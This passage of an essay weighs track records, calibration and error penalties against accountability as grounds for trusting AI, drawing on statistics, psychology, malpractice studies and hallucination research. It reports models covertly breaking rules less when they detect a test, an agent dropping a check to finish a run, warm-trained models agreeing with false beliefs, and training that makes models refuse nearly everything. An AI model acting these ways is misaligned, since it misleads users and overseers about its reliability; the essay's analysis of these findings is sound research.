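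A track record is weaker evidence for a language model than for aspirin, however. Aspirin is the same molecule in every packet, and doctors had decades to observe its effects. A company can replace a language model overnight, and a hospital that prefers verified accuracy to explanation would then have to verify the new model.

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree with Ryan that AI systems lack the motives that trust requires. But they think AI doesn't need to be trustworthy in this sense, as long as developers make it reliable and tell users how reliable it is.

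The main example for this view is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls alleging that someone has mistreated a child. If the score is high enough, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate. The score tends to rise as more allegations come in, even if they come from parents in a custody battle who keep reporting each other. A screener who knows about this weakness can discount the score. A tool that somehow cared about the child would be more useful only if it also made better predictions.

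Dorsch and Deroy draw on findings that people are better at judging how far to rely on a system when they can see a reliability score, such as F1. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag, with recall (R), the share of cases it should have flagged that it did flag. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A tool with 80% precision and 50% recall has the same F1 score, about 0.62, as a tool with 50% precision and 80% recall. In child protection, the first tool would miss half of the children at risk, while the second would miss a fifth but raise many more false alarms. Screeners would need to see both precision and recall, and even then they would not know which of today's calls the tool has misjudged.

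### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 300 tax questions and it answers all of them correctly. It may still make mistakes. A chatbot that gets one question in 200 wrong has a better than one in five chance of answering 300 in a row correctly.

If the true error rate is p, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

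(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, is about 3/n. For 300 clean answers, that is 3/300, or 1%. A chatbot with an error rate of 1% or more would give 300 clean answers in a row less than 5% of the time, so the test supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%.

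Stronger claims require many more test questions. To support an error rate below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 answers with no errors. A single error also raises the number of questions needed to support "below 1%", from 300 to about 473.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) contains an objection to computational reliabilism. Durán and Pozzi imagine a generally reliable system for diagnosing cancer that tells one patient she is healthy when she is not, and they ask whether physicians may go on relying on it. The answer depends partly on the size of the system's record. One miss in 300 cases puts an upper bound of about 1.6% on the rate of such misses, while one in 3,000 puts it at about 0.16%. Neither figure determines what anyone owes the patient, and physicians should still find out why the system missed her cancer, since the cause may affect other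 patients like her.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test questions are independent and resemble those users will ask. Correct answers to three hundred rewordings of one question about ISAs are poor evidence that a system will be right about inheritance tax. Durán and Pozzi use the phrase "the tyranny of the few" for a more general worry, that people rarely have all the relevant evidence about a system and so may give too much weight to the few indicators they have.

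### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a firm uses a language model to fill in tax forms. One form in 100 contains an error, each error costs £5,000, and a clerk can check a form for £20 and will catch any error. Without the check, the firm would lose an average of 1% of £5,000, or £50, per form, so the £20 check is worth paying for.

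A check that catches every error saves money if the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error exceeds the cost of the check. Here the two are equal at an error rate of 0.4%. By the 3/n rule, the firm would need about 750 clean forms to support the claim that its error rate is lower than that. After 300 clean forms, its record would still be compatible with an error rate just under 1%, at which the firm would lose nearly £50 a form to save £20 if it stopped checking. A check that misses some errors is worth less, and at a 1% error rate a clerk who caught fewer than 40% of them would not be worth £20.

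Accountability determines who pays for the errors in this calculation. If the firm's customers bear the losses, the firm saves £20 by skipping the check and a customer loses £50 on average. If the firm can recover £4,000 of each loss from the software company, its expected loss is only £10, so it has no financial reason to check, even though the check would save the two companies money overall. Liability rules can help by making whoever decides about the check bear the losses from skipping it.

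It also matters who repairs the system. If someone finds and fixes the cause of an error, every later form benefits, but a calculation about a single form leaves out this benefit. A firm that answers to nobody may just correct the form without looking for the cause.

Once the firm has measured the 1% error rate, however, whether the model has anything to lose doesn't change the calculation. If having something to lose made the model more careful, the measured rate would already include that effect. A customer may still want an apology for an error, but that doesn't change the calculation either.

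### Chatbots that keep changing

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), P. D. Magnus writes that he believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, though he knows it could be wrong. He asks whether a chatbot could earn even this modest trust, and doubts that a success rate could help, because chatbots are "moving targets".

ChatGPT's record is not evidence of how accurate Google's Gemini is. Engineers may adjust a chatbot even between major updates, so ChatGPT's record last month may not apply today. Accuracy also varies with the topic and with small differences in how someone words a question. Magnus therefore thinks it makes no sense to give a single percentage of true answers for chatbots. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, it is also hard to tell whether it has improved in general or its developer has fixed only that answer.

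A defender of track records can agree that chatbots have no overall accuracy and ask for claims about specific uses instead. An accountant's clients care about accuracy on tax, not average accuracy across unrelated subjects. A tax office could test one version of a model on one task, with one way of putting the question, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes.

This is a good answer for an organisation that can keep its model fixed. Each change would require at least 300 new questions with known answers to support "below 1%". The saver at home can neither keep the model fixed nor retest it. He may not know which version he is using, and he has probably never seen a score for questions about ISAs. So Magnus's objection does not refute the view that a good record is enough, but it does mean that many chatbot users have no relevant record to go on and can only check the answers that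 matter.

### Reliable but not safe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, grants that generative AI is generally reliable but denies that people should trust it. He objects that it is not "safe", meaning that its answers could easily have been wrong. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He considers this parachute statistically reliable but thinks nobody should trust it.

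The parachute example is less convincing than it first appears. A parachute that failed on one jump in 100 would kill many people, so its success rate alone is reason enough to refuse it. Pritchard says that parachutists carry a reserve so that they could not easily be left without a parachute, not because the main one has a low success rate. But the reserve also improves the success rate. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same jump only once in 10,000.

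His lottery example separates safety from reliability more clearly. A woman who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right. Pritchard says that she does not know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. He adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket because of the odds. You would be, but the ease of checking explains that just as well. If the ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning £5 million, tearing it up throws away 50p on average, and looking up the result takes almost no effort.

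Pritchard may be right that knowledge requires safety, but someone deciding whether to act has a more practical reason to care about safety. A parachute that nearly fails every time may not keep its 99% record in damp weather or after careless packing, so near misses are evidence about what will happen when conditions change. Reliability in Durán's sense already accounts for this, because it concerns how a system would perform across a range of cases.

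Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe because of the way it goes wrong. Chatbots invent facts and sources, then usually withdraw them as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign that they are indifferent to the truth, rather than confused or lying. Johan Fredrikzon has called this condition "epistemic indifference". Chatbots have learned to imitate experts, so they usually give true answers, but they can also easily give false ones. Pritchard adds that AI systems that describe images can go badly wrong after changes to the pixels that no human would notice.

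None of this shows how easily a particular chatbot goes wrong on a particular question, and Pritchard gives no error rates. The work he cites on pixel changes, by Su and colleagues, tested programs that sort images into categories and dates from 2019, about three years before ChatGPT's release. Indifference to the truth would not by itself make errors likely either, since a thermometer can be accurate without caring about the truth.

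People can test whether a chatbot could easily have been wrong by asking it for the ISA limit 100 times, rewording the question, adding irrelevant details, or insisting that the correct answer is wrong. If it gives the right figure every time, it is hard to see how it could easily have given another. If its answer changes, Pritchard is right about that chatbot and that question. Someone still has to judge which wordings are too strange to count, but his claim is otherwise empirical. It may well be true of questions about obscure court cases and false of questions about the capital of France.

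He seems to accept this when he says that people could rely on AI as they rely on a good device if developers solved these problems. He also allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check its answers.

### Records gathered in tests

A language model, unlike a thermometer, may behave differently when it is being tested, because details in its input, such as an unusually tidy problem or an invented company, may make the test obvious. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. They also found evidence that this awareness partly caused the difference.

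If a model behaves better when it detects a test, 300 clean trials are evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Running 30,000 trials of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same bias.

The best reply is to gather the record from real work. The firm with the tax forms could let the model complete them as usual, then pick some at random for the clerk to check, so the model would have no staged test to detect. The problem is also likely to be smaller for plain questions of fact, since the 2025 finding concerned covert rule-breaking and a model has no obvious reason to give a different ISA limit in a test than in real work.

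Checking an AI system's real work is a good way to measure ordinary errors, which are common enough to count and minor enough to survive. It is not a good way to measure rare disasters, because building up a long enough record would mean taking the risk that the record was meant to rule out. Nobody should give an AI agent control of a power grid, for example, to find out how often it causes a blackout. In such cases people need limits on what the agent can do, such as the separate approvals that DeBardeleben proposes.

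## Whether facing consequences makes people more accurate

The argument that nobody should trust a speaker with nothing to lose depends on people giving better answers when they have something to lose. If they don't, a tax adviser's licence protects his clients less than they think, and a chatbot's lack of one matters less.

One way to test the assumption is to raise the stakes on a question people often get wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get this wrong, although a quick check would catch the mistake.

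Enke and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi several problems that tempt people into reasoning mistakes. Some students were offered no prize, some an ordinary one and some a very large one. Those offered the very large prize tried harder, taking about 40% longer, but their answers were only slightly better or no better at all. The threat of losing a career might make people think more carefully than the chance of a prize does.

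### Having to explain a judgement

Accountability might work better than a prize, because someone who expects questions has to think about how to answer them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on this. In a typical one, some participants learn that they will have to justify their judgements to another person, while the rest expect to remain anonymous.

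Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under special conditions. People must know before they form a judgement that they will have to answer for it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and sound reasoning rather than a particular conclusion.

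Suppose a junior accountant has to defend her view of a doubtful deduction to a senior partner. If she knows he approves of the deduction, it is easiest to agree with him. If she has already told the client it is allowed, she will probably look for arguments that she was right. She has reason to consider every objection he might raise only when she has no position to defend and does not know what he thinks.

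More careful thinking can also make a judgement worse. Someone who predicts a student's grades from her hours of study tends to make a less extreme prediction after also hearing irrelevant details about her life. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and accountability can strengthen it, apparently because people who expect to justify a prediction try to use everything they have heard.

Experienced professionals respond to their audience too. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) later surveyed the research and also found mixed effects, citing work that links accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance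 evaluations.

A client is a poor audience for a tax adviser by Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. He usually knows less about tax than the adviser does, and the adviser knows he wants a smaller tax bill. An adviser who fears losing him has a reason to tell him what he wants to hear. A professional tribunal is a better audience, but it reviews very few of the adviser's answers.

### Judging people by their methods or their results

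An employer can hold people accountable for how they reach a decision or for how it turns out. Until fairly recently, most researchers who compared the two favoured judging the method. Simonson and Staw found that people accountable for outcomes were more likely to keep putting money into a failing choice because of what they had already spent on it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, since it adds pressure without telling him how to hit the ball.

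Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. A forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency lasted ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. Its 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They all had the same training in forecasting methods, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different kinds of accountability.

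One group was accountable only for the accuracy of its forecasts. Another was accountable only for its methods, and earned points for things like updating forecasts often and writing explanations that other forecasters found useful. A third group was accountable for both, weighted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they took the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), squared it, and added the squares together. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is

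(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the method group 0.33. The outcome and method groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually, and on a second measure of error, the overall difference between individuals in the outcome and method groups could have been due to chance.

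This result is limited evidence that consequences improve judgement, because the forecasters in the outcome group had little to lose except their place in a ranking. They also received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The method group learned what had happened, but didn't get a detailed breakdown of its accuracy scores until the season was over. So the experiment can't show whether the outcome group did better because it answered for its results or because it had better information about its mistakes.

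A comparison with forecasters who answered to nobody has the same problem. Their average forecasts scored 0.41, much worse than the outcome group's 0.28, but they also received no feedback, and the groups were not well matched to begin with.

Judging forecasters by their methods did not make them more accurate than the other forecasters, but it helped other people learn from them. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the method group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes made the readers more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from.

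### Practice and feedback

Klein studied expertise in fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and stayed sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

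In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The expert's environment must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns, for example, can sometimes detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Share traders have no such signs to learn, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict its future price.

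Neither condition involves a penalty for error. The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier compared professions in which people become expert through experience with those in which they don't. He put test pilots in the first group and stockbrokers in the second, though both have a lot to lose. A pilot finds out within seconds how an aircraft responds to the controls. A broker may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was good, and even then may not know whether he was skilful or lucky.

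Auditors appeared in both groups. They can be expert at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, even though the threat of losing their licence applies to both tasks. The difference may well arise because they seldom learn about the frauds they missed.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. A penalty for wrong predictions would not have helped, because his predictions kept coming true.

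Kahneman and Klein suggest that the experts Klein studied were less prone to overconfidence "perhaps in part" because overconfidence put them in personal danger. For a fire commander, that danger is a collapsing roof rather than a punishment for error. They also observe that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise. An engineer may refuse to judge a material she has never worked with, and a chatbot that did the same would be more useful. But these professions have all three features, so the observation doesn't show how much the consequences contribute.

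This part of their account is still widely accepted. Larrick and Feiler's later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

The best way to find out what a sanction does would be to remove it for some professionals but not for others like them. The US military has come close to doing this. Under the Feres doctrine, which dates from a 1950 Supreme Court decision, members of the armed forces generally cannot sue the United States for malpractice by military doctors, but their spouses and children can (Congressional Research Service, *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine*, 2021).

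Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) used a difference in patients' right to sue to study whether the threat of a lawsuit changes hospital care. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), active-duty patients could not sue if military doctors treated them on a base, but could if they went to a civilian hospital under contract. The study's records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

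Military and civilian hospitals might provide different care for reasons unrelated to the right to sue, so Frakes and Gruber also looked at retirees and family members, who could sue in either place. If the gap in care between the hospitals was larger for active-duty patients than for the other two groups, the right to sue was a likely cause. As a second test, they looked at active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue, after some base hospitals closed.

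Both methods gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to these patients in deaths, hospital readmissions or the other outcomes they examined.

The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to have made doctors do more without making their patients detectably healthier. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Deaths and readmissions are crude measures that could miss benefits such as a correct diagnosis that spared someone months of pain. Service members are also healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a fixed salary.

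Nor does the study show how doctors would behave if they faced no consequences at all. Even when a family member sues over care on a base, the defendant is the United States. A military doctor whose patients cannot sue may still care about his career and his colleagues' respect. (Since 2020, service members have also been able to ask the Department of Defense for compensation, though they still cannot take it to court.)

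*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a review of 37 studies by Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), also found that most showed no association between the risk of liability and the quality of care. It found no link between that risk and avoidable admissions or readmissions.

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, objected that the review had pooled subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk, which may have hidden a real effect. Physicians often know little about the law and don't react to actual differences in their legal risk, so a reform they haven't noticed is a poor test of deterrence. The criticism of the review is fair, but it applies less to Frakes and Gruber, because the doctors in their study did change how they practiced.

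Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found that treatment may have improved after legal reforms that held doctors to higher clinical standards, but did not detectably worsen after reforms that limited damages. One possible reason is that a higher standard tells doctors what to do differently, while the threat of larger damages only gives them more reason to worry.

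### Motive and skill

The clearest evidence that punishment works comes from Fehr and Gächter's experiments, in which cooperation collapsed unless people could punish each other. But the participants didn't need to find anything out. Each member of a group of four received 20 units of money and could put any of it into a shared project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 units and the group as a whole gained 0.6. The group earned the most if all four contributed everything, but each member earned more by keeping his own money, whatever the others gave.

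In some rounds, participants could pay one unit to take three away from another participant. The groups changed after every round, so a person who punished a freeloader would not benefit if the freeloader behaved better later.

Later experiments showed that whether punishment helps depends on whom people punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, participants punished generous contributors as well as freeloaders, sometimes enough to cancel the benefit of punishment.

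A participant who kept his 20 units understood the rules and chose what paid him most, so he had not made a mistake. The threat of punishment changed which choice paid most. A threat can also get an adviser who knows the ISA limit to read a client's form when he otherwise wouldn't bother. But an adviser who mistakenly believes the limit is £25,000 will still give the wrong answer unless the threat makes him look it up.

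Sanctions act on motive and effort, while feedback acts on skill, but each can affect the other. An adviser who worries about a complaint may keep up with changes in the rules, and a forecaster who doesn't care about her score is unlikely to study it. Fear of sanctions can also lead people to hide mistakes that their colleagues could have learned from.

The deterrence argument is strongest for an AI agent like the one in DeBardeleben's example, which drops a check because doing so finishes the run. A person tempted to take that shortcut would usually know it was wrong, and a sanction might stop her. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that wrongly accepts £25,000 as the ISA allowance. The chatbot gains nothing from the mistake, and a human adviser who made it would need to learn the right figure.

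## How errors are penalised when a language model is trained

A chatbot gains nothing by telling a saver the wrong ISA limit, but its developer's training and tests often reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

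DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Most tests of language models are scored like an exam that gives no marks for a blank and takes none away for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other guesses, the second will score higher because some of its guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer containing made-up facts.

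OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but developers use benchmark scores to choose their data and methods and to decide which version of a model to release, so a version that guesses more has an advantage. In a revised version of that paper's argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

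Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors partly to grading and partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from other facts, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that never appear, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species has probably missed many others. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from this stage to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. It will rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear many times. Developers could later train the model to answer "I don't know" when a birthday was not in its training text, but ordinary grading gives them little reason to do so.

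### Making a wrong answer cost more than silence

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The tester picks a threshold t, which is how confident the model should be before it answers. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

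p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better than abstaining only if its expected score is more than 0. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by (1 − t) and rearranging gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of being right about an obscure ISA rule. Under ordinary grading its expected score from answering is 0.6, so it should answer. Under the penalty its expected score is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know. If its chance of being right were 80%, its expected score under the penalty would be 0.2, so it should answer.

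Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT used to do it. Stating the threshold in the question is less common, and it matters because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. A model that responds properly to a stated threshold could be used in both cases. Few users would think to state one, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the company would usually have to choose it for them.

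The penalty's effect also depends on how well the model estimates its chance of being right. If a chatbot is wrongly 95% confident that the ISA limit is £25,000, it will give that answer even at a confidence threshold of 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points.

### Where a model's feedback comes from

Test scores are one of several kinds of feedback a model can receive, and some kinds depend little on whether its answers are correct.

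In the first stage of training, the model is adjusted so that its predictions better match the training text. These adjustments last, but they make the model better at matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. They favour true statements only indirectly, because much of what people write is true. A model trained on an old web page with an out-of-date ISA limit learns the out-of-date limit.

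Later, the developer usually has people compare pairs of answers, then trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This also has a lasting effect on the model, but the feedback reflects reality only if those people check the facts. Someone who doesn't know the ISA limit may well prefer a clear, friendly answer that gets it wrong. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that this kind of training makes models tend to agree with their users. If a researcher asks a chatbot to criticise her interpretation of an experiment, it may simply agree with her.

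Developers also set problems that a computer can mark, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that has to pass certain tests. A program that crashes has failed whether or not anybody liked it, so this feedback comes from reality, and it also changes the model permanently. However, a program can pass by handling only the cases that the test covers. For questions of fact, the computer compares the model's answer with one that somebody wrote down earlier, which may be wrong or out of date. Many of the questions people ask an adviser, such as whether to save or pay off a loan, have no agreed answer to compare with.

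Once people are using the model, it can get feedback from tools. A chatbot might look up the ISA limit on a government website, or run a program and get an error message, and then correct itself. This feedback can be excellent, but like a user's correction it does not change the model itself, and it lasts beyond the conversation only if the product stores a note of it. Access to search also does not remove the reason to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary grading still favours a guess over an admission of ignorance when a search finds nothing useful.

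### Training a model to please

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate. The researchers took about 1,600 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

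*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher in the warm models, but the averages in the published version are smaller than that range suggests. The average increase was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees with him.

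Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models did nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

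The study is limited evidence about the effect of human approval, because the models learned to imitate warm replies and nobody rated their answers during training. Still, if the people who rate answers like warmth, rewarding their approval could have a similar effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human preferences made models more helpful but less accurate. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction and finished tasks, none of which is the same as truth. A tax adviser who fears losing clients may similarly tell them what they want to hear.

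### Scores when wrong answers lose points

A simple way to make a model guess less is to have it answer the same question twice, judge whether the two answers agree, and abstain if they don't. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested this on four leading models from 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Subtracting each model's score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers from its accuracy gives the share of questions it got wrong.

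| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it for all four models. The check improved every model's score when each wrong answer lost one point.

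Kalai and colleagues then stated in each question how much credit the model would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as this credit rose, without any further training, but not nearly enough. The two largest credits, 75% and 90% of the credit for a right answer, are equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong one. Without the check, all four models scored below zero under those penalties, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

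Newer models do better when wrong answers lose points. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, then scales the total to between −100 and 100. Around its launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026 the best score Artificial Analysis reported was 33, and by September it was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the new set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

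Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong and gives no full answer to the other 10%. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and mostly declines the rest.

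Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 9 points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. If each of the same wrong answers lost 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, though either model might abstain more if the question stated the larger penalty. These questions are hard, so 22% is not a good estimate of the chance that a chatbot is wrong about the ISA limit.

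The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 1%.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can use the penalty to train a model as well as to test it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

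The right reward for abstaining is hard to set. *KARL* (2026) argues that a fixed reward tends to make models too cautious, so that they withhold correct answers as well as wrong ones. It instead varies the reward according to whether any of the model's attempts at the question was right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also varies the reward, for models that search the web. If the model has an estimated chance p of getting a question right, the basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p, so before any further adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above one half.

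Training can also go badly wrong while appearing to succeed. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how a penalty meant to discourage guessing can teach a model to refuse nearly everything. If most of the training questions are too hard for the model, answering loses points on average, so training makes the model less likely to answer. Part of this effect applies to all questions, so the model also starts to decline questions it could get right. The less it answers, the fewer right answers training can reward, and the slower it recovers. Developers normally add a second training term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward.

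Meanwhile the average score climbs from below zero towards zero, because a model that doesn't answer loses no points. A developer watching the graph would see steady improvement. In one experiment, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve within ten training steps. A larger model eventually started answering again, but Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

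They found a second fault in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that rescales the scores within each group of answers. When the model rarely answers, the rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but after rescaling it has the same effect as a penalty of 1, for which 50% is enough. The model would therefore learn to make guesses that the scoring rule was meant to prevent.

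Che and colleagues suggest making the model answer every question and state its confidence, then withholding the low-confidence answers once the model is in use. Training rewards the model for being right and for stating its confidence accurately, using a version of the Brier score from the forecasting tournament. The confidence part of the score is best when the model reports its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while reporting 100% gives 0.4. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration and increased the number of questions answered.

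*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to stating the threshold in the question. A fixed penalty trains a model for only one balance between answering and abstaining, so this method trains the model to follow whatever threshold the question gives. Its calibration results were competitive with those of other methods.

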